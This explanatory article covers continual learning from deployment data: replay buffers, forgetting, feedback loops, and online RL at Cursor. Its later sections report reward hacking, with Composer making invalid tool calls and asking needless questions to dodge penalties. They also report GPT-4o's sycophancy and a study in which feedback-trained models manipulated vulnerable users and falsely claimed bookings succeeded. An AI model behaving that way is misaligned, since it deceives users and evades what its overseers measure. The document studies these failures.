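# Continual learning from deployment data by replaying recent events: rare-event amplification, drift and forgetting

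## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of new data while trying to keep what it learned before. Models need it after release because prices change, new frauds appear, and people ask about events that happened after training ended. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and many fraud detectors use neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. Deployment means using a checkpoint to serve real users, and deployment data is the inputs, outputs, feedback and outcomes that the operator records during that use.

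Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots), give the usual formal definition. A model meets tasks 1 to T in order. Each task t brings a dataset D(t) of inputs x with correct answers y, and the inputs follow a different distribution in each task. The aim is a single set of weights θ that minimises

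Σ (t = 1 to T) E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(t),

where f_θ(x) is the model's output and L is the loss, a number that grows with the error. The sum counts every task, old and new, but training reaches the tasks one at a time, and by task T the earlier data may be gone or too large to go through again. Live traffic is messier still, since nothing in it marks where one task ends and the next begins, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article of January 2026, points out.

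### Ways to adapt after release

Occasional retraining is the simplest way to update a model. The developer trains a new version on the old and new data, tests it and swaps it in. Fully retraining an LLM costs so much that Chen and colleagues call it impractical for frequent knowledge updates.

An operator can update a model's weights frequently without a full retrain by training the current checkpoint a little further on recent deployment data, perhaps every night or every week. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, sells this as a service. A customer connects an openly available model to its own applications and collects data on how well the model does, and the platform retrains the model automatically. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights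 on top of them.

The remaining option leaves the weights unchanged and puts notes or examples into the model's context, the text it can draw on while producing an answer. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chatbot Claude appears to remember its users because the software around it stores information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay of August 2026, describes today's continual learning as made up entirely of such arrangements and criticizes AI agents' failure to learn from rare events in their work. A note has no effect if it never reaches the context, whereas weight updates can give a rare event too much influence, as the worked example below shows.

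Large developers mostly describe released LLMs as fixed. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). In the same remark, he said he would like systems to learn online from experience, and that "today's systems don't do that" (Asianet Newsable, *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit*, 2026). A month earlier, he had told Kantrowitz that the problem "has not been cracked yet" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed LLMs as "largely static".

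That post also proposes a remedy, which Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes. During a "wake" phase, the model takes input and holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During a "sleep" phase, it takes no input; training moves that information into newly opened parameters, then continues on examples the model generates. In a test on a succession of unfamiliar languages, a model trained this way forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while one given ordinary further training forgot them. This is a research result, and the article presents the method's use in Google's products only as a possibility.

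### One turn of the update cycle

Operators who update a model's weights from deployment data follow much the same cycle whatever the product. Suppose a payments company uses a model to flag suspicious transactions. The company handles a million transactions a week, and 100 of them belong to a new kind of fraud. The base rate, meaning how often an event occurs in the population the model serves, is therefore 1 in 10,000.

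1. Log. The service records each transaction, the model's output and any later outcome. Victims report fraud, whereas an ordinary payment usually leaves no comment, so the unusual cases already have the fuller records.
2. Select. A filter picks the records worth training on. Suppose it keeps 90 of the 100 frauds and one in a hundred of the ordinary payments, about 10,000. Fraud now makes up 0.9% of the data, some 90 times its base rate.
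3. Store. The selected records go into a replay buffer, the limited store from which training later draws its examples. If the deletion rule spares incidents and discards routine records first, the share of fraud rises again.
4. Sample. Training draws examples from the buffer, often the same ones many times. Replay is the name for this training again on stored or regenerated examples. Prioritised replay draws some examples more often than others, usually those with large errors. If each fraud is ten times as likely to come up as each ordinary payment, about 8% of the draws are frauds, or 1 in 12.
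5. Update. Each draw changes the weights, and a badly wrong answer changes them more. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, the push on the correct answer's score equals one minus the probability the model gave that answer. A fraud to which the model gave a 1% chance pushes with a force of 0.99. A payment it judged correctly with 95% confidence pushes with 0.05.
6. Test. The team compares the new checkpoint with the old one. A test set made up largely of past incidents will reward a model that raises too many alarms, and one with no incidents in it will miss the problem altogether.
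7. Release. The new checkpoint goes live and begins to generate the next round of data. Data from the version now in training is on-policy; data from any other version is off-policy. A model that flags more payments also sends more of them to human reviewers, who then find and label more fraud for the next log.

The effects of selection and sampling multiply. In the example, the filter favours fraud by a factor of 90 and the sampling rule by a factor of 10, so the odds that a training example is a fraud are 900 times the odds in live traffic. The company may want this, because 100 cases among a million would otherwise barely change the weights. But the model will overestimate how likely fraud is unless someone corrects for the training mix. The usual correction is an importance weight, which scales an example's update to offset its being sampled more or less often than it occurs. Here each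 sampled fraud would get 1/900 of the weight of a sampled ordinary payment. This restores the original balance but also the difficulty of learning from so few cases, and many systems correct only partly.

### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new data. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989) gave the classic demonstration, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the figures. A small network first learned the 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then it trained on the 17 "twos" sums alone. Its score on the ones fell to 20% within five rounds, 1% after ten and zero by the fifteenth. At first, the network got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

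This sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. The network used the same weights for both sets of sums, and the second round of training fitted them to the twos without anything to keep them accurate on the ones. People forget gradually. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned a second list of word pairs lost the first bit by bit, but when McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its performance on the first list collapsed. Networks that learned both lists together did not show this collapse. Replay uses this difference by mixing old examples into new training, which makes learning tasks in sequence more like learning them together.

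A network that scores zero on old material has not always lost all of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks could often relearn such material very quickly, although French adds that later work found cases of deeper loss. He also reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated the interference in highly regular domains by first training the network on a random sample from the domain. That would seem to favour LLMs, which are first trained on enormous amounts of text. But Transformer argues that forgetting remains as inevitable in modern LLMs as in the toy networks, and that some evidence suggests larger ones may forget more.

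A system should learn from new input without losing what it already knows. Psychologists and engineers call the difficulty of doing both the stability–plasticity problem. Larger or more frequent updates reduce the time a company is exposed to a new kind of fraud, but they also make the model more likely to lose older skills. Replay can ease this trade-off, but only if the replayed examples cover the abilities at risk.

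### Recent or historical replay, world drift or behaviour drift

Recent replay repeats events from the latest period of deployment. Historical replay repeats older data, or outputs from an earlier model, to preserve existing abilities. Conflating the two causes much confusion, and the literature makes this easy to do. Chen and colleagues use "rehearsal" to mean training on stored or regenerated samples from previous tasks to counter forgetting, while *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the research paper behind Google's post, mentions "dreaming" methods that replay recent experience. Replaying last week's transactions fifty times helps a fraud-detection model learn more from them, but it doesn't help the model recognise a type of fraud that last appeared two years ago, and the extra training may make it lose that older skill faster.

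Replaying historical data teaches the model something false when the correct answer has changed, for instance because a country has a new prime minister. Whether old data helps or harms the model therefore depends on what has changed.

World drift is change over time in the inputs or their correct answers. Behaviour drift is change over time in how the model responds to the same inputs. Suppose the payments company's alarms double in a month. Fraud may have doubled, in which case an unchanged model would have raised the extra alarms too. Or fraud may have held steady while a new checkpoint, trained on too many replayed incidents, flags payments that the old one let through. The company can distinguish these explanations by running both checkpoints on the same stored transactions.

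A fixed checkpoint can go out of date through world drift while its behaviour stays the same, apart from any randomness in its answers. Customers can also see behaviour drift without training anything. AI Central's newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's pinned model names, each tied to one frozen snapshot, with OpenAI's tier names, which can switch to a different checkpoint. A customer using a tier name may get different answers to the same question without changing its own software.

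### Are weight updates needed at all?

Some researchers and commentators think that general-purpose LLMs don't need further training after deployment. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context window might hold all six months of that experience. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out this case before arguing against it. Models already learn from a handful of examples within a session, and each generation handles longer tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, places such in-context learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Mowshowitz doubts that learning on the fly works at present, and asks what would happen to it when the model resets every two months. Written notes, at least,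 can be passed to the next model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel first replies that keeping information in context takes far more memory than keeping it in weights. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token (roughly a word or part of one) in its context, so a context of two million tokens would fill about 640 gigabytes. He estimates that the model's weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, some 35 million times less. He also thinks the compression is useful in itself, because fitting experience into weights forces the model to learn general lessons. Lessons confined to one session also don't reach other users, even though deployment is where a developer learns what people use a model for and where it goes wrong.

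The memory figure is a weaker objection than it looks, because Patel himself lists working methods for shrinking the stored context and doubts that architecture is the real obstacle. A more serious problem for his argument is that weight updates need far more examples than in-context learning does. The online learning that companies have shipped therefore teaches one objective shared across huge numbers of users, as with the code-completion model Cursor Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. One office produces far less data, and even less about rare events. The obvious way to increase a rare event's effect on the model is to repeat it in training.

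Patel's preferred solution is on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model that still has a long session in its context acts as the teacher. The base model attempts the work without that context, and training pushes its prediction for each token toward the teacher's. This requires no outside measure of success and does not make the model memorise the transcript. However, the teacher must have inferred the right lesson from the session, because training would transfer a mistaken one into the weights just as readily.

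Continual learning also carries safety and reliability risks. Transformer warns that malicious users could teach racism to a model that updated after every piece of feedback, and that enough well-meant updates could erode its original training. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM's Gabe Goodhart says customers trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, while a model that kept learning might treat different users differently.

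Experiments so far favour combining weight updates with lookup in an external database. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented elections, disasters and sports results set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and then further trained existing models on generated articles and questions about these events. Inc. Russia reports that their method, Synapse, brought Llama 3.1 to 73.67% correct answers, against 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. Its advantage was clearest on questions that required linking several events. For exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, searching an external database still worked better. The researchers therefore suggest using both, but they have not yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

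## How user interactions become training data, and how the model shapes them

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on live traffic, and its engineers have described both systems. Both use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, each action receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. The model's way of choosing actions is called its policy, which is where the terms on-policy and off-policy come from.

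### Turning behaviour into a reward

Users rarely grade a code suggestion. They press the Tab key to accept it, or they carry on typing, and the operator has to turn that behaviour into a number. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward for the code-completion model, Tab. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

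0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor reports that the model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

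Small logging decisions determine what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method, built on a free coding plug-in. The plug-in logs an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass, so it may log a rejection while a programmer is still reading the suggestion carefully. RLinf did not have enough real users to train on, so an LLM scored the completions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. This is good evidence that the training code works, but it doesn't show whether programmers would have liked the result.

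### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is a coding agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explained why Cursor had added training on real use. A computer is fairly easy to simulate but a user is not, and training on real sessions removes the need to guess how the user would react.

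Each cycle starts with the current checkpoint serving users. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's data systems condense billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

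Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. It reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time the user waits) | −10.3% |

The company reported these results itself, without giving the number of users or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the behaviour the reward draws on, so they are weaker evidence than an independent measure of code quality would be. For example, an agent could raise the share of its edits that stay in place by attempting only safe edits, while doing less useful work.

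### Why Cursor prefers fresh data

The short cycle keeps Composer's data on-policy, or nearly so. The reason lies in the way RL estimates an update. For Tab, Jain gives the standard formula, the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity. Training raises the probability of each recorded action in proportion to its reward, and the average of these changes moves the weights towards a higher average reward.

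The average has to be over actions chosen by the current model, but after one update, the logged actions come from a slightly different model. Suppose the old checkpoint took some action in 50% of cases and the new one takes it in 5%. The old log then has ten times too many examples of that action, so each should get an importance weight of 0.1. An action that has gone from 1% to 50% needs a weight of 50, so a few lucky or unlucky examples can dominate the update. If the old checkpoint never took an action, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples.

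Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and that they need large batches to see any progress. Off-policy data would add to the difficulty and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For instance, if an old checkpoint explained its edits too little, training on its log would push the new model towards longer explanations. Each further pass over the same log would do so again, even after the new model had begun to explain too much, because the log would contain no complaints about overlong explanations.

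Tab's cycle is faster still. Jain puts the time needed to release a checkpoint and collect the next batch at 1.5 to 2 hours.

Training only on recent data makes it harder to learn from rare events. A five-hour window is about one thirty-fourth of a week, so a problem that comes up once a week will be missing from most batches. To learn more from it, a team has to keep records for longer, up to a set age limit, and accept some off-policy data.

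### Two faults in Composer's reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing structured requests named tool calls. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

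Discarding bad examples can make the model produce more of them. Suppose success gets a reward of +1 and failure gets −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. A valid attempt then gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call gets no reward, because the filter removes it before training. Training therefore makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

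In the other case, part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made. Composer could be penalized for a risky edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall while monitoring the live model and changed the reward. An offline test of coding skill might well have missed it, since Composer could still write the code.

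Jackson and colleagues think that live training is more exposed to reward hacking than simulated training, because the model can exploit every part of the logging and scoring system. They also think that hacks are harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object. Simulated training also produces hacks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor found more of them in a later version of Composer, after training it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. But hacks are harder to get away with in live training only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Users must also notice the harm and dislike it, and those who prefer flattery, as in the ChatGPT case below, may not object.

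### Learning from the user's next message

An accepted edit or a thumbs-up yields one number for a whole response, while a written reply can show which part was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses such replies in a form of self-distillation, the technique Dwarkesh Patel favours for learning from long work sessions. In the paper, the teacher's extra context is a single message from the user.

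Their method takes the conversation so far, x, the model's response, y, and the user's next message, o. The same model then reads the original request again with o added as a hint. For each token of the response it already gave, the method compares the probability of that token with and without the hint:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎),

where yᵢ is the i-th token and y₍<i₎ stands for the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of tokens for which this log-ratio is positive and lowers it where the log-ratio is negative.

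In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet". The user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. When the model is conditioned on that complaint, it assigns lower probabilities to the words after "YES". If the probability of one of them fell from 60% to 6%, its log-ratio would be log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the update would make the model less likely to produce that word. An unrelated next message, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after a draft email, leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so the model learns very little from it.

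The main experiment used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. In about 6,000 of them, the user never replied to the first answer, so they provided no training signal. The remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions. WildFeedback contains roughly 3% of a larger collection called WildChat, chosen for signs of feedback such as complaints and corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table gives scores before and after training for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

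| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, selected chats | Qwen3-8B, selected chats | Qwen3-8B, random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the answer) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
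| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, made small gains. With the selected chats, the only decline larger than 0.1 points was the smaller Qwen model's 1.2-point drop in maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this drop mild, although it is about 13% of a score of 9.0. They suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably. The larger model did better on every benchmark with the selected chats than with the random ones, so choosing unusual, feedback-rich records helped in this case.

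When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its knowledge score from 58.1 to 51.2. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had written many of those responses, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The self-distillation runs also used these off-policy responses. Correcting for this exactly would have required the probabilities that the original models gave to each token. The logs do not contain them, so Kleine Buening and colleagues accepted a biased approximation.

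In further tests with simulated users, a Qwen3-4B model that was adapted to one user's preference for short, casual answers beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model adapted to that too. A larger model learned three preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. But these preferences were compatible (fewer emojis, less filler praise and less formatting), so the test shows little about forgetting when new lessons conflict with old skills.

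A method that adapts this quickly will also adapt to malicious users. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the method maximises the hidden reward of whoever is talking to the model. They warn that users could steer the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour through repeated interaction, because the log-ratio does not distinguish honest corrections from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets feedback, but have not tested this as a defence.

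Cursor has since used a similar comparison with hints that do not come from users. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a single run of a coding agent can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell from one final reward which step went wrong. According to the Indian Express, Cursor inserts a short hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools when the model has called one that does not exist. The model's predictions with the hint in view then serve as the training target for that step.

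### How a model's choices select its next training data

In all these systems, the model's actions help determine which events the operator records, and those records train the next model, creating a feedback loop. When Tab shows no suggestion, the user has nothing to accept or reject. If Tab wrongly predicts that programmers using a rare language will reject its suggestions, it will show them none, unless randomness in its choices occasionally makes it show one. Without those occasional suggestions, the log will contain no evidence of the error. Likewise, when Composer makes fewer edits, there are fewer examples from which to learn good editing.

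Suppose the payments company handles equally many payments from hotels and electronics shops, and its reviewers can inspect 1,000 flagged payments a week. They find fraud in 10% of the payments they inspect from each group. By accident, the first fraud model flags 600 hotel payments and 400 electronics payments, so the reviewers record 60 hotel frauds and 40 electronics frauds. These records seem to confirm the model's mistake. A new model trained on the raw counts will attribute 60% of fraud to hotels and flag 600 hotel payments again the following week.

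A small real difference has a larger effect. Suppose the company starts again with 500 inspections in each group, but reviewers find fraud in 11% of the electronics payments they inspect and still 10% of the hotel payments. Dividing the inspections in proportion to these rates would give electronics about 52% of them. But if each week's model trains only on the previous week's records and divides the inspections in proportion to the number of frauds found, the ratio of electronics to hotel inspections grows by 10% each week. Electronics gets 72% of the inspections after 10 weeks, 92% after 25 and 99% after 50.

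Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a result of this kind for software that tells police where to patrol. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball, and an officer patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn along with the one drawn. The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of where crime happens.

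When the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, so it does not reveal that the rates are equal. The distribution of that value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. When the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the share of balls for the district with more crime grows until that district gets every patrol.

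Residents also report crimes regardless of where the police patrol, just as customers report fraud that no reviewer has seen. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. In their simulations, which used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, an accurate split between one pair of districts would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the data included only discovered crimes, the first district ended up with all the patrols. If reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the paper's equation gives it about 60% for these rates, a much smaller error.

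The remedy is to account for how often the police patrol each district. If patrols go to one district 90% of the time, the software should drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other district. The chance of adding a record is then proportional to the true crime rate. Residents' reports don't need this correction, because patrols did not produce them. An importance weight would have the same effect without discarding any records. The payments company only needs to divide frauds by inspections, which gives 10% for both 60 out of 600 and 40 out of 400.

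Ensign and colleagues also applied the remedy to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in a simulation that retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the filter, its predictions varied wildly from run to run; filtering its inputs made them fluctuate around the correct proportions, though still with a lot of noise. The policing simulations assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that real crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. Any such correction also needs some inspections everywhere. If the payments company stops checking hotels, it has no hotel records to give more weight to, so it should keep inspecting a small random sample of payments that the model did not flag.

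### When users reward the wrong behaviour

A model trained on complete records can still learn the wrong behaviour if people reward answers that are bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

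OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

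The release tests did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Cursor's claim that real users expose reward hacking may not hold for sycophancy, because people who enjoy being agreed with may give a thumbs-up to a fault that harms them, whereas programmers soon notice a broken edit. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

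Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other LLMs to simulate users. In each round, the current model talked to these users and was then trained on their positive and negative ratings. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned harmful habits within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. When its booking tool failed, a booking assistant told customers their tickets were booked, because admitting the error brought poor ratings.

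Real users are rarely all so easy to exploit, so Williams and colleagues also made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while still treating the other 98% properly. Suppose an answer that suits the user scores +1 and one that doesn't scores −1. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that distinguishes the two groups can average 1. The gain is only 0.04, but training can still find it. Because the model could tell the susceptible users apart, they changed how it treated them without being oversampled.

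A gain of that size would be easy to overlook in average user ratings, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour from exploitable ratings, so the effect is not limited to one small model. The study's main weakness is that no real people took part, and Williams and colleagues describe some of their simulated ratings as unrealistic for most users.

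The GPT-4o episode and this study both concern the ratings themselves, and neither tests replay. OpenAI has not attributed the problem to repeated training on stored events, and Williams and colleagues did not vary how long their system kept conversations or how often it reused them. A replay buffer filled with such ratings would repeat whatever bias they contain, but neither source measures how much the repetition would add to the problem.

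The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety examples into every round of training, and in one setting these made up as much as 75% of the data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the model did better on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another LLM remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the assistant from lying about tickets. But the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let those conversations through.

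## What the replay buffer keeps and for how long

A replay buffer holds a fixed number of events. Once it is full, storing a new event means deleting an old one, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which to delete. That rule affects how many rare events the model trains on and how old they are, even if training samples the buffer uniformly.

### Keeping the newest events or a sample of all of them

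First-in-first-out (FIFO) storage is the simplest rule. Each new event replaces the oldest one, so a buffer with B slots holds the last B events. At a million transactions a week, 1,000 slots would cover only about ten minutes of the payments company's traffic.

Reservoir sampling gives every event since the start of the stream the same chance of being in the buffer. The first B events fill it. After that, the n-th event gets in with probability B/n and overwrites a slot chosen at random. To see why this works, suppose that each of the first n − 1 events is in the buffer with probability B/(n − 1). The new event overwrites any given stored event with probability (B/n) × (1/B) = 1/n. Each older event is therefore still in the buffer afterwards with probability

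B/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = B/n,

which is also the new event's chance of getting in. The operator only has to count events and needn't know how long the stream will be. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) describes reservoir sampling as standard in online continual learning, where the model learns from a stream as it arrives.

The two rules keep very different shares of incidents after a burst. Suppose a stream of 100,000 events has one incident per 1,000 events until the last 1,000, which contain 50, for a total of 149. A FIFO buffer with 1,000 slots holds the 50 recent incidents, which make up 5% of its contents. A reservoir of the same size holds each event with probability 1/100, so it contains 1.49 incidents on average, or about 0.15%. It has a 61% chance of holding none of the 50 recent incidents and a 22% chance of holding no incidents at all.

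Which buffer is better depends on whether the burst lasts. If it was a brief attack, the FIFO buffer gives the model incidents at 34 times their share of the whole stream. But if one event in 20 will be an incident from now on, the FIFO buffer has the right proportion of incidents and the reservoir has too few. After another 100,000 events at the new rate, incidents would still make up only 2.6% of the reservoir.

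In quiet periods, a FIFO buffer may instead hold no incidents at all. At the normal rate, the chance that 1,000 consecutive events contain no incident is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Training then has no incidents to replay, whatever sampling rule it uses. The 50 incidents from the burst would be gone after 1,000 more events.

### Giving each class its share of the slots

Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, proposed a rule for streams in which some classes of event are much rarer than others. Their class-balancing reservoir sampling (CBRS) stores everything until the buffer is full. After that, the treatment of a new event depends on its class:

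- If the class has never been the most numerous in the buffer, the event goes in and overwrites a random member of the class that currently is.
- If the class is or has been the most numerous, the event replaces a random stored event of its own class with probability m/n, where m is the number of that class in the buffer and n is the number seen so far.

The second step is reservoir sampling within each class, so the stored examples are a random sample of that class's whole history. The buffer keeps every event from a class that has fewer events than an equal share of the slots. With two classes and 1,000 slots, an equal share is 500, so all 149 incidents in the example stay.

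| Storage rule (1,000 slots) | Incidents in the buffer | Of these, from the burst |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 50 (5%) | 50 |
| Reservoir, on average | 1.49 (0.15%) | 0.5 |
| Class-balanced | 149 (14.9%) | 50 |

If the stream continued, incidents would take up more slots until they filled half the buffer, however low their base rate. Chrysakis and Moens also propose weighted replay, which draws each stored event with a probability inversely proportional to the number of events of its class in the buffer. Half of all draws would be incidents straight away, and each incident would be drawn 5.7 times as often as each ordinary event. The odds that a training example is an incident would be 670 times the odds in the stream, even though the method doesn't use the model's errors to choose examples.

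To test class-balanced storage, Chrysakis and Moens cut some image classes to as little as 1% of their images, then trained a network on the classes one after another. They used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. With a 1,000-slot buffer, class-balanced storage gave 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 54.7% for a reservoir, and 40.2% on CIFAR-100, against 28.1%. Both methods used weighted replay, which draws rare examples more often but can't recover discarded ones, so the gap comes from what the buffer kept.

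Class-balanced storage has less of an advantage as the buffer grows. On clothing images, it beat the reservoir by 66.5% to 53.7% with 100 slots, but only by 77.1% to 75.2% with 5,000. More recent work still finds that class matters when slots are scarce. *CARES* (2026), which uses a frozen, pretrained network to pick varied examples, reports that allocating slots by class is critical when the stream is imbalanced.

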